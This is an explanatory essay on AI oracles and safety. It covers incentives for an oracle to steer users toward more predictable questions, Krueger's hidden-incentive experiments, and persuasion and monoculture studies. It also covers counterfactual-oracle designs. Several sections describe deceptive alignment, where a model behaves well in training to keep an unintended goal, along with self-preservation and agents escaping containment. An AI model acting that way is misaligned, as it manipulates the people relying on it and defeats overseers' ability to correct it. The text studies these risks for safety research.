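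An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with something else. The instrumental convergence thesis, named in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The agents need not be ambitious or afraid of death. Bostrom compares this to filling out a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble rather than because they have a drive to do it. Philosophers still dispute whether a randomly chosen goal would favour survival or resources more often than not.

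An oracle can act only by answering questions, so it would have to pursue any of these goals through its answers. A hospital might ask whether to renew its subscription to the oracle, a government whether to pay for a larger data centre, and the developers whether its errors are bad enough to justify retraining it. In each case, the answer that helps the oracle could differ from the true one.

### What the argument assumes

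Bostrom's argument about survival begins with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". A system that aims only to answer the current question well has no such goal, and gains nothing from still running tomorrow.

An oracle can deliberately steer its users only if it takes the scores of later answers into account, its present answer can raise those scores, and it can foresee which answers would raise them. Many systems fail at least one of these conditions. A program that forecasts rain fails the second, because it can't make the weather more predictable. A music service may fail the third, because it may change its listeners' tastes without having any way to work out how.

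### An honest forecast and a steering forecast

A retired teacher keeps her savings in a fund that invests in shares and lets her move her money only in December. Each January she asks an oracle how likely the fund is to lose money that year. The oracle's developers score each forecast with the rule from the mole example.

The fund has a 28% chance of losing money, and the oracle scores 0.8 on average if it forecasts 28%. If it announces 59% instead, it scores only 0.7 on average, because the forecast doesn't change the fund's chance of a loss. But the higher forecast frightens the teacher, and in December she moves her savings to a cautious fund that loses money in 11% of years. That fund's results are easier to predict, so the oracle scores 0.9 on average for honest forecasts about it.

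| Year | Score if the first forecast is honest | Score if the first forecast steers her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.5 |

An episodic objective counts only the score of the current answer, so it favours the honest forecast, which scores 0.8 against 0.7 for steering. A cumulative objective adds up the scores of all three answers and favours steering, which totals 2.5 against 2.4 for honest forecasting. Neither objective includes the teacher's income, which may fall if the cautious fund grows more slowly.

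Designers of reinforcement learning often use something in between, in which later scores count for less. Each year's score r is multiplied by a further factor of γ, a number from 0 to 1:

total = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃

If γ is 0, the objective is episodic, and if γ is 1, it is fully cumulative. Steering loses 0.1 in the first year and gains 0.1 in each of the next two, so it scores higher than honesty when γ + γ² is greater than 1, or when γ is above about 0.62. If the teacher keeps asking forever, the threshold falls to 0.5. Over twenty years with γ at 1, steering scores 17.8 and honesty 16. A small influence on the teacher therefore adds more to the oracle's total the longer she keeps using it.

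An episodic objective does not prevent every kind of influence. If the teacher could move her money immediately, the forecast might change the result it was scored on, as the forecast of a bank run did. Nor does the objective restrict what the oracle does before it answers. Without a deadline, an oracle could seek more data and computing power to answer one question better, which is why Bostrom's 2005 goal limited it to five seconds and specified circuits.

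Whether the system learns to seek influence also depends on what the developers treat as one answer. If they score a chat assistant on a whole conversation, it can earn reward for early replies that prepare the user for later ones, as happened in the advice setting of the Williams experiment.

### When developers choose between versions

As with the bank forecasts, developers can bring back a reward for influence when they choose which version to keep, even if every score in training is episodic. Suppose they train two versions of the teacher's oracle, and by chance one exaggerates the risk of shares. They give each version its own group of users and compare scores in the third year. The alarming version earns 0.9 and the honest one 0.8, so the developers keep the alarming one. Their comparison rewarded that version's effect on its users, so the version didn't need to count later scores or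 foresee anything.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that a learner causes in its own future data. For example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers, leaving an audience that is easier to predict. An incentive to cause such changes is hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. The researchers built small experiments to find out what would reveal such an incentive.

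In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two numbers drawn from bell curves centred on zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round but removes the uncertainty about the other number in the next. A learner passes the test if it keeps predicting zero.

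In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training method counts only the current round, so the learner ought to defect. Cooperating counts as failure here because it means the learner has started to give up points now to earn more later.

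Learners trained by ordinary methods almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as how fast each one learns. Learners in large populations often failed, even though the scores and the underlying training method had not changed. Larger populations and shorter intervals both made failure more common. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to invest in its future, and frequent selection gives that learner more chances to be copied.

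Some learners failed even when selection took place after every round, so selection over longer periods cannot be the whole explanation. A learner that cooperates now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperators usually start the round in a better position. A method that selects only by score wrongly attributes the resulting high scores to cooperation. The same error occurred in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. With γ, the weight on future rewards, set to 0 and no selection between learners, the learner still cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. Designers can therefore specify an episodic objective and still end up with a system that behaves as if it had a cumulative one.

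Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. In the teacher's case, developers would give her a different version of the oracle every January. The alarming version would still lose 0.1 on its own forecast, but its rivals would benefit. Swapping brought failures close to their original level in both tests, although with ten learners and selection after every round, cooperation still appeared up to 20% of the time.

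Their last experiment simulated a news service. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in the subject, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict what users would click. In 20 runs with population-based training, the network became accurate sooner than in 20 runs without it, and both the audience and its interests changed faster. Among equally accurate networks, population-based training was associated with larger changes above 60% accuracy and smaller changes below it. Context swapping did not work well in this experiment.

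The researchers wrote the shifts in interest and loyalty into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can enlarge them. The two tests are deliberately small. The game-playing learner has a single adjustable number, so the effect of selection is easy to see, but the test doesn't show how often the same thing would happen in a large model. Developers who occasionally choose between two releases apply much weaker selection than population-based training does, though their comparisons can cover weeks of use.

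### Goals that form inside a model

Training could also produce a model that plans ahead by itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a model a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer. The paper contrasts it with a bottle cap, which was designed to keep water in but does no searching itself. Many trained models probably don't search either. But a model might solve varied problems better if it searched through possible plans and picked the best. It would then need a goal for comparing them, and training would keep any goal that led to good scores.

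The goal a system learns in training can differ from the one its designers had in mind. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people mostly pursue things like food and companionship, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues describe a program trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. Similarly, an oracle could learn to tell the truth or to keep its future scores high. Both goals lead to the same answers as long as no answer affects a later question.

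An inner optimiser might behave well in training to keep a goal its designers didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. In another of their examples, designers train a robot to go to corner A of a small grid, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot will run five times, and the designers will correct it only after the first or second run. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, they leave its goal as it is, and it reaches B on the other three. An oracle that behaved this way would answer honestly during training and start steering its users after release.

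This behaviour requires a goal that extends past the next correction, some knowledge of what training is selecting for, and an expectation that the corrections will eventually stop. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage such a goal, but they think it is most likely when a task requires planning from one episode to the next. Training on unrelated questions requires no such planning, which counts in favour of simple oracles, but training on months-long research projects would require a lot.

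### Goals copied from people

A model might pick up long-term aims from the text it learns to predict. In his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio argues that people write in pursuit of goals, and that a model trained to imitate their writing also reproduces patterns that carry those goals. Self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing, so imitation could strengthen the instrumental reasons for seeking them that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Bengio suggests that this may explain some of what models have done after learning that a newer version would replace them.

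Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about that year's International AI Safety Report, mentions early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness in some of the most advanced models. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether somebody is testing it. A deceptive inner optimiser would need this knowledge to tell when corrections had stopped.

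Bengio wrote his essay after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks. His explanations are hypotheses about agents, which developers reward for completing tasks with software tools. An oracle made from a language model would have learned from the same human writing as these agents. If developers then trained it on ratings or on answers they could check, it would also share some of their reinforcement learning, but it would lack the tools and the practice in using them. The incidents make it more plausible that training can produce goals nobody specified, but they are not evidence that an answer-only system has tried to influence the questions it later receives.

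### Influence through words alone

An oracle without tools could steer people only through what it told them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well current models can persuade people through conversation. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

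The human persuaders were strong opponents. Some had reached the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the subjects and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuaders won prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
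|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching and spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. Their results improved, but by too little to rule out chance. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

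The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its messages to about the debaters' length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far each group of persuaders moved opinion than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had made things up, so an oracle could probably steer people with wrong answers about as easily as with right ones.

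The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on a new decision about donating. The effect of a frightening forecast the teacher heard in January might likewise have largely worn off by December. But an oracle she consulted every week could keep renewing it, and the researchers list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work.

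The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about low-stakes matters, so the results may not carry over to a trusted oracle's advice about savings. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a model would try to steer anyone, because the researchers told the models what to argue for and gave them a strategy that had worked before. An oracle seeking easier questions would have to work out for itself which answers would lead users to ask them.

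### When truth alone decides the answer

Defenders of oracles can accept all these findings and still reject the conclusion. They argue that a powerful agent is dangerous because it chooses its outputs for their effects. If its overseers plan to refuse a request, it makes a different one. An oracle that works as intended chooses its answer by a criterion such as truth, which does not depend on what anyone will do next. The share fund has a 28% chance of a loss whether the teacher plans to sell or hold, so the oracle answers 28%. Her decision will have consequences, but the oracle did not choose the number to bring them about. Self-fulfilling forecasts are the exception, because their truth depends on how people respond.

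On this view, a more capable oracle gives more accurate answers but has no more reason to steer its users than a weak one. It might know exactly which forecast would frighten the teacher, and explain this to her if she asked, but still report 28%. Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that a predictor can honestly predict what agents will do without being an agent itself.

Yudkowsky may be right that finding good answers takes a powerful search, but a powerful search can still be narrow. Ordinary chess programs have long been able to beat the best human players, yet they do nothing to stop people switching them off, because they search only through moves on a board. An oracle that searched only through possible answers for the most accurate one could be just as narrow. Krueger's ordinary learners almost always ignored an available reward for influence, which is consistent with this view.

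Yudkowsky argues that to build an oracle, designers would first have to give a machine the goal of affecting the world only through its answers, in the way they meant. He thinks this goal is very hard to specify, though he does not claim that an oracle is impossible. Suppose the designers attached an infinite penalty to every other effect. A spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on things outside the computer, so just running the machine would incur the penalty. Every option would then carry the same infinite penalty, and the machine would have no basis for choosing between them.

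The two sides can agree that an oracle whose answers depended only on the truth would not steer the teacher, and that one that maximised its total score would. They disagree about which kind is likely to result from training. Developers could test for the difference by asking the same question twice, once when the user can act on the answer and once when she can't. A truthful oracle would give the same forecast both times, but so would a deceptive inner optimiser that recognised the test. Matching forecasts would therefore reassure the defenders more than the critics.

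They also disagree about how much planning good answers require. To forecast the teacher's fund, an oracle only has to calculate from data it already has. Finding a cure for pancreatic cancer requires new experiments, and an oracle that recommends the most informative ones is choosing its outputs partly for their effects on what it will know later. If developers can confine that planning to the question being asked, the defenders' argument still holds. Yudkowsky expects powerful optimisation to go beyond the limits its makers imagine. His example is natural selection, which favoured humans for leaving descendants and produced a species that has altered much of the Earth's land.

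## When most people ask the same system

An oracle that never tried to steer anyone could still do harm if most people relied on it. Each answer might be reasonable, but the harm would come from the number of people acting on the same answer. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults already reported using AI every day.

Suppose a hundred towns lie along a river, and each has an engineer who must estimate how high the next great flood will rise so the town can build a levee. The flood will reach the same height in every town. Local records are poor, so an engineer working alone is typically off by a metre. The oracle is typically off by half a metre, so every engineer has a good reason to ask it.

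### Errors that no longer cancel

When the engineers work alone, some estimates are too high and others too low. A regional planner who averages all hundred estimates is typically wrong by a tenth of a metre, because most of the errors cancel. Once every engineer copies the oracle, the average is the oracle's figure, and the planner is typically wrong by half a metre. The region's estimate is now worse, although each town's is better than before. If the oracle's figure is too low, the flood overtops every levee at once, and no dry town is left to help its neighbours.

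Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this problem in 2021 under the name "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because its failures coincide.

Most real cases fall somewhere between independence and copying. Suppose N estimates each have a typical error of σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If the errors have no overall bias, the average of the estimates has an expected squared error of:

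σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

As N grows, this falls towards ρσ² instead of zero. The table applies the formula to a hundred estimates, each typically wrong by a metre.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Number of independent estimates that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 m | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 m | 4.8 |
| 0.77 | 0.88 m | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1 |

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. It was 0.78 without the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Human forecasters'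 errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to research that Spiro cites. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the formula's upper limit for any number of models.

The correlation, however, overstates how far the models share faults. Two perfect forecasters who knew that each event had a 50% chance would both be off by 0.5 in the same direction on every question, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 although neither had made a mistake. A clearer sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

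Exam questions avoid the problem of chance because they have a right answer from the start. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

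Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. This shows how little a second application helps when employers' systems agree, though it doesn't measure unfairness, since some of those rejected were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down.

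Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that even independent models may agree in this way, just as two independent students tend to fail the same hard questions and fall for the same tempting wrong answers. When they adjusted for difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, where a mistake that every model makes looks just like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, even those appeared independent, though they presumably have much in common. The correlation reappeared as they added more varied models. They could not determine whether the agreement came from the difficulty of the questions or from similarities between the models.

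The cause hardly matters to an engineer who wants a second opinion, since a second model that fails on the same questions gives her little protection. It matters more to the planner, because the region loses less by replacing people with the oracle if those people also find the questions hard and make the same mistakes.

### Whether competing systems would help

Several companies might sell oracles, and competition would protect people to the extent that the oracles made different mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 113 forecasting questions and looked for the best way to combine five forecasts. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model trained for forecasting differed more. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, leaving Grok 4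 out of the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it ranked only third on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. The researchers did not calculate margins of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined forecasts from 15 models on 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. The plain average of the forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A weighted combination, fitted to earlier questions, reduced the error to 0.241. The weights favored models whose errors were unlike the others' and hardly favored accurate models. In a separate comparison, the models' errors were on average about twice those of a play-money prediction market, even when the market's prices were taken from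 the date each model's training data ended.

Systems therefore differ in useful ways, but someone has to find and weigh the differences. People who get the same answer from two leading assistants probably overestimate how much they have learned from the agreement.

The evidence of uniformity is weaker for open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar answers even to creative requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined its main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that much of the similarity arises because answers to the same request naturally resemble each other. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. They leave open whether the uniformity is real.

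### From people to models and back

Errors that models share will damage people's collective judgement only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. From February 2023, the crowd's forecasts had moved towards what the models would later predict, but they had also moved towards what eventually happened. After Spiro accounted for the movement towards the actual outcomes, the crowd had moved only 0.23 points towards the models for every 10 points that separated them, which could easily be chance.

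The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Its participants were skilled forecasters, whose squared error was about half that of the best of the three models, and some of the forecasts came only two months after ChatGPT appeared. The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary users, who have less reason to doubt an answer.

Spiro also compared the errors by subject. Before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate events in the same subjects as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. For technology, both overestimated by 25 points. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with so few subjects and questions, chance could easily explain the change. Spiro concludes that the models inherited their biases from human writing, and warns that they could confirm mistakes people already make.

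If models also learn from what people write after consulting them, their answers can return to them as training data. Suppose the oracle learns from old reports that the flood will reach four metres. The engineers repeat that figure in their new reports, and the next version of the oracle trains on a hundred recent documents that all agree. Unlike the bank forecast, which settled on a figure that made itself true, the flood forecast doesn't affect the river and only makes people more confident.

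Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this circle mathematically. One system exchanges estimates with N − 1 users, who also keep taking measurements of their own. The system gives each user's estimate a weight λ₁, and each user gives the system's estimate a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The users treat the system's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The system then learns from their exaggerated confidence. Each trip from the users to the system and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by:

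R = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If R is 0.9, the echo of a measurement fades to 0.5% of its original strength after fifty trips, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If R is 1.1, the echo grows to 117 times its original strength after fifty trips and outweighs new measurements, so the group becomes certain of a wrong figure. With a hundred users, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough to push R above 1. A million users would not necessarily cross that threshold more easily, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

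Qiu and colleagues prove that when R is above 1, the estimates never settle on the truth, but the error could be small. If the engineers' early measurements err independently, their average is already nearly right, and the group might lock in a mistake of a few centimetres. The danger is greater if the river changes. If new building upstream made floods higher, engineers caught in this feedback loop would go on believing the old figure. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the system learns without people, such as direct readings from river gauges, and the researchers acknowledge that both counteract the lock-in.

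They also simulated the circle in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played a hundred people with different opinions on each of four controversial questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an expert who summarised their opinions and reported the summary back to them. On every question, the characters ended up close together near one extreme. But they received no new evidence, and a hundred copies of one model probably agree more readily than a hundred people.

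Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages, expecting it to fall when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. The trend turned downward at all three replacements they could study. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active individuals, all six measures of variety showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. A loss of variety also does not show that users have come to believe something false, since people also come to agree when they learn the truth.

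Model output does end up in the training data of later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of other companies' models. A few lines of prompting could later produce Sydney-like behaviour in a model from Meta. The harm was small, but the character had spread to another company's model without anyone intending it.

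Later work supports parts of the circle but does not confirm the whole. In a simulation of a hundred authors, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) found that variety in language fell faster and further when a shared model kept learning from its users' writing. Adapting the model to each author preserved some variety, though Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Including people in groups of models may also help them resist the loss of variety. In a story-revision experiment described in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), groups made up only of AI lost variety, while mixed groups kept a better balance between variety and creativity.

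### When the shared answer is right

A widely used oracle could also spread corrections. If engineers had long underestimated floods because they copied an old textbook, one accurate answer could fix the mistake in a hundred towns. Whether the circle reinforces truth or error would depend on the beliefs it starts with. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups of AI models that started mostly right converged on the correct answer, while groups that started mostly wrong became confident in an error. A correct minority lost to the majority at least 71% of the time.

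Experiments show that AI can correct people's mistaken beliefs. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) cites research in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But people sometimes resist an AI's answers. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants agreed with the AI more on questions of fact than on questions of opinion, and in 19.3% of cases they moved away from its position. This resistance reduces both the harm from bad answers and the benefit from good ones.

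In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants discussed doubtful claims with an AI over a month. They judged the claims better with its help but did not become better at reasoning independently. Their agreement with the AI in conversation also rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. Some of that increase may have been justified trust, because the AI did help, but people who can't judge an answer alone also can't tell when their trust is no longer justified.

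### Dependence on the answers

After twenty years of copying the oracle, the towns might have no engineer who could estimate a flood from old records. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people who expect a machine to take over a task, and their employers, invest less in learning it, which makes the machine harder to do without. Institutions would adapt too, so an insurer might refuse to cover a levee built to any figure but the oracle's, and a court might treat departing from the oracle's advice as negligence. An engineer who suspected an error would then take a personal risk by acting on her suspicion.

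Kulveit and colleagues place this kind of dependence within a larger argument. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue, for example, need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less responsive to them. AI that replaced people in these roles could weaken that incentive everywhere. Any company or state that kept people in charge, and was slower as a result, would be at a disadvantage against its competitors. People could therefore permanently lose their influence even if no AI sought power and each system did what its developers asked.

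Most of that argument concerns machines that do people's jobs, whereas an oracle would still leave people to build the levees, pay the taxes and serve in the army. The part that applies most directly is about government, where politicians might keep the right to decide but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Anyone who reviewed those decisions might need more AI to understand them. The evidence is historical comparisons, not measurements of people losing influence to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress.

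People have had similar fears about search engines and encyclopedias, and societies have learned to live with both. Wikipedia also gives millions of readers the same answer, and a newspaper can copy one of its errors, which an editor then cites the newspaper to support. But a search engine usually lists several sources, and Wikipedia shows its references and every edit. An oracle could cite sources for much of what it said, but if it worked out something no person had known, there might be no human source to check.

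Systems that recommend videos and news are the closest precedent, and researchers have studied them for years. According to Qiu and colleagues, some experiments found that these systems trap people in echo chambers, others found the opposite, and systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion. The precedent therefore gives little support to either side.

### What the owner could do

Whoever controlled a widely used oracle could change what millions of people read without persuading an editor or passing a law. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions in one night. That change was meant to help users, but the same access would let an owner slant answers about an election. If 30 million voters consulted the oracle and the slant changed one mind in a hundred, it would move 300,000 votes. Each user would see only their own answers, so outsiders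 might notice the slant only if they asked the same questions from many accounts and compared the replies.

Experiments have produced mixed results on how long such influence would last. Hackenburg's team had people discuss British policy with an AI, and most of its effect on their opinions was gone five to ten months later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, short conversations made people's moral judgements either harsher or more lenient, and the shift was stronger at a follow-up at least two weeks later. Neither study tested a source that people consult every day and have come to trust.

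The owner could also keep the best answers private. Bostrom conceded in *Re: Passive AI* that an oracle's operator would have this power. Someone planning to seize a government could ask the oracle which officials were likely to cooperate, which laws offered a pretext, and how opponents would respond. Accurate answers would be enough, even if the oracle had no ambition of its own. Developers can train a system to refuse such questions, but that does not protect against an owner who can remove the refusals.

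Seizing power has always required help from many people, and some of them may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues count this among the main restraints on governments, since even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. An oracle's owner could do without the lawyers, analysts and strategists who might have objected or leaked the plan, but would still need soldiers and officials to carry it out.

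Giving more people access to equally good oracles would reduce the owner's advantage, because journalists, courts and opposition parties could ask what the owner was planning and how to stop it. It would also let more people ask dangerous questions.

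## Ways to stop an answer from earning reward through its effects

An oracle can gain by steering people only if its score depends on what they do after reading its answer. Designers have proposed removing that dependence by hiding some answers from everyone, limiting what the oracle may say, scoring rival oracles against each other, and fixing in advance which honest answer the oracle must give. These proposals change what training rewards, so they don't stop an owner from using accurate answers to do harm.

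### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It supposes that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and does whatever earns the most reward. It also supposes that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release the oracle from confinement, which would give it the highest reward possible. An ordinary oracle would therefore give that answer. If its developers always switched it off before anybody read its answers, it would gain nothing by persuading people, but it would also have no reason to answer correctly.

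One proposed solution is the counterfactual oracle. A city might, for example, ask one each Monday in summer how many people will die from the heat that week.

1. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anybody will read it.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer, which it does with a small probability, such as 1 in 50.
3. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automated system stores it, waits until the end of the week, looks up the number of deaths in a source chosen beforehand, and scores the answer.
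4. If the device does not hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the developers switch it off. Only then do they read the answer.

The reward is therefore:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here F is the number of deaths, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)². E is the event that the device hides the answer, and I_E is 1 if that happens and 0 if it does not. The expected reward is:

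E[R] = P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

The oracle earns reward only in weeks when its answer, o, is hidden. Nobody reads o in those weeks, so it cannot change the number of deaths, F. The proper scoring rule therefore gives the oracle the highest expected reward for answering E[F | E], the expected number of deaths given the event E that nobody reads the forecast.

P(E) multiplies the expected reward of every answer equally, so hiding answers less often doesn't change which answer is best. It does slow learning, though. A city that asks about 13 questions a summer would provide a scored answer roughly every four years if 1 in 50 answers were hidden, and every 77 years if 1 in 1,000 were. The device that decides when to hide an answer must also be unpredictable. If the oracle could predict that people would read its answer, it would earn zero whatever it wrote and have no incentive to be accurate.

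Suppose that without a forecast, 400 people would die in a week. The oracle answers 400, the city opens cooling centres, and 150 people die. The forecast was useful because it prompted the action that made it wrong. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to negate themselves.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that, under this design, the oracle never has both the motive and the ability to influence the world. When people read the answer, the oracle can influence the world but always earns zero reward. When it can earn a reward, it would still gain from a more predictable world but has no way to bring one about. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same design as two copies of the world, the real one,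 in which people read the answer, and another in which they do not. Because the reward depends only on the second copy, the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

Both explanations assume that the oracle cannot manipulate the automated scorer. They also assume that the oracle's objective is episodic, since otherwise it could use the answers people read to make next summer's questions easier.

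### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It learned to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0 for the last. If investors and customers do see the forecast, the profit becomes:

profit = 0.7 × c + 0.6 × o

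Here c is what the company would have earned with no announcement, and o is the forecast. If c is 6 and the oracle announces 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. For the forecast to be right after people have heard it, o must equal 4.2 + 0.6 × o, so the oracle would have to announce 10.5.

An oracle scored on its published forecasts would get a perfect score by announcing 10.5. The company would then earn 75% more than if the oracle had said nothing. The counterfactual oracle announces 6 and is wrong by 1.8.

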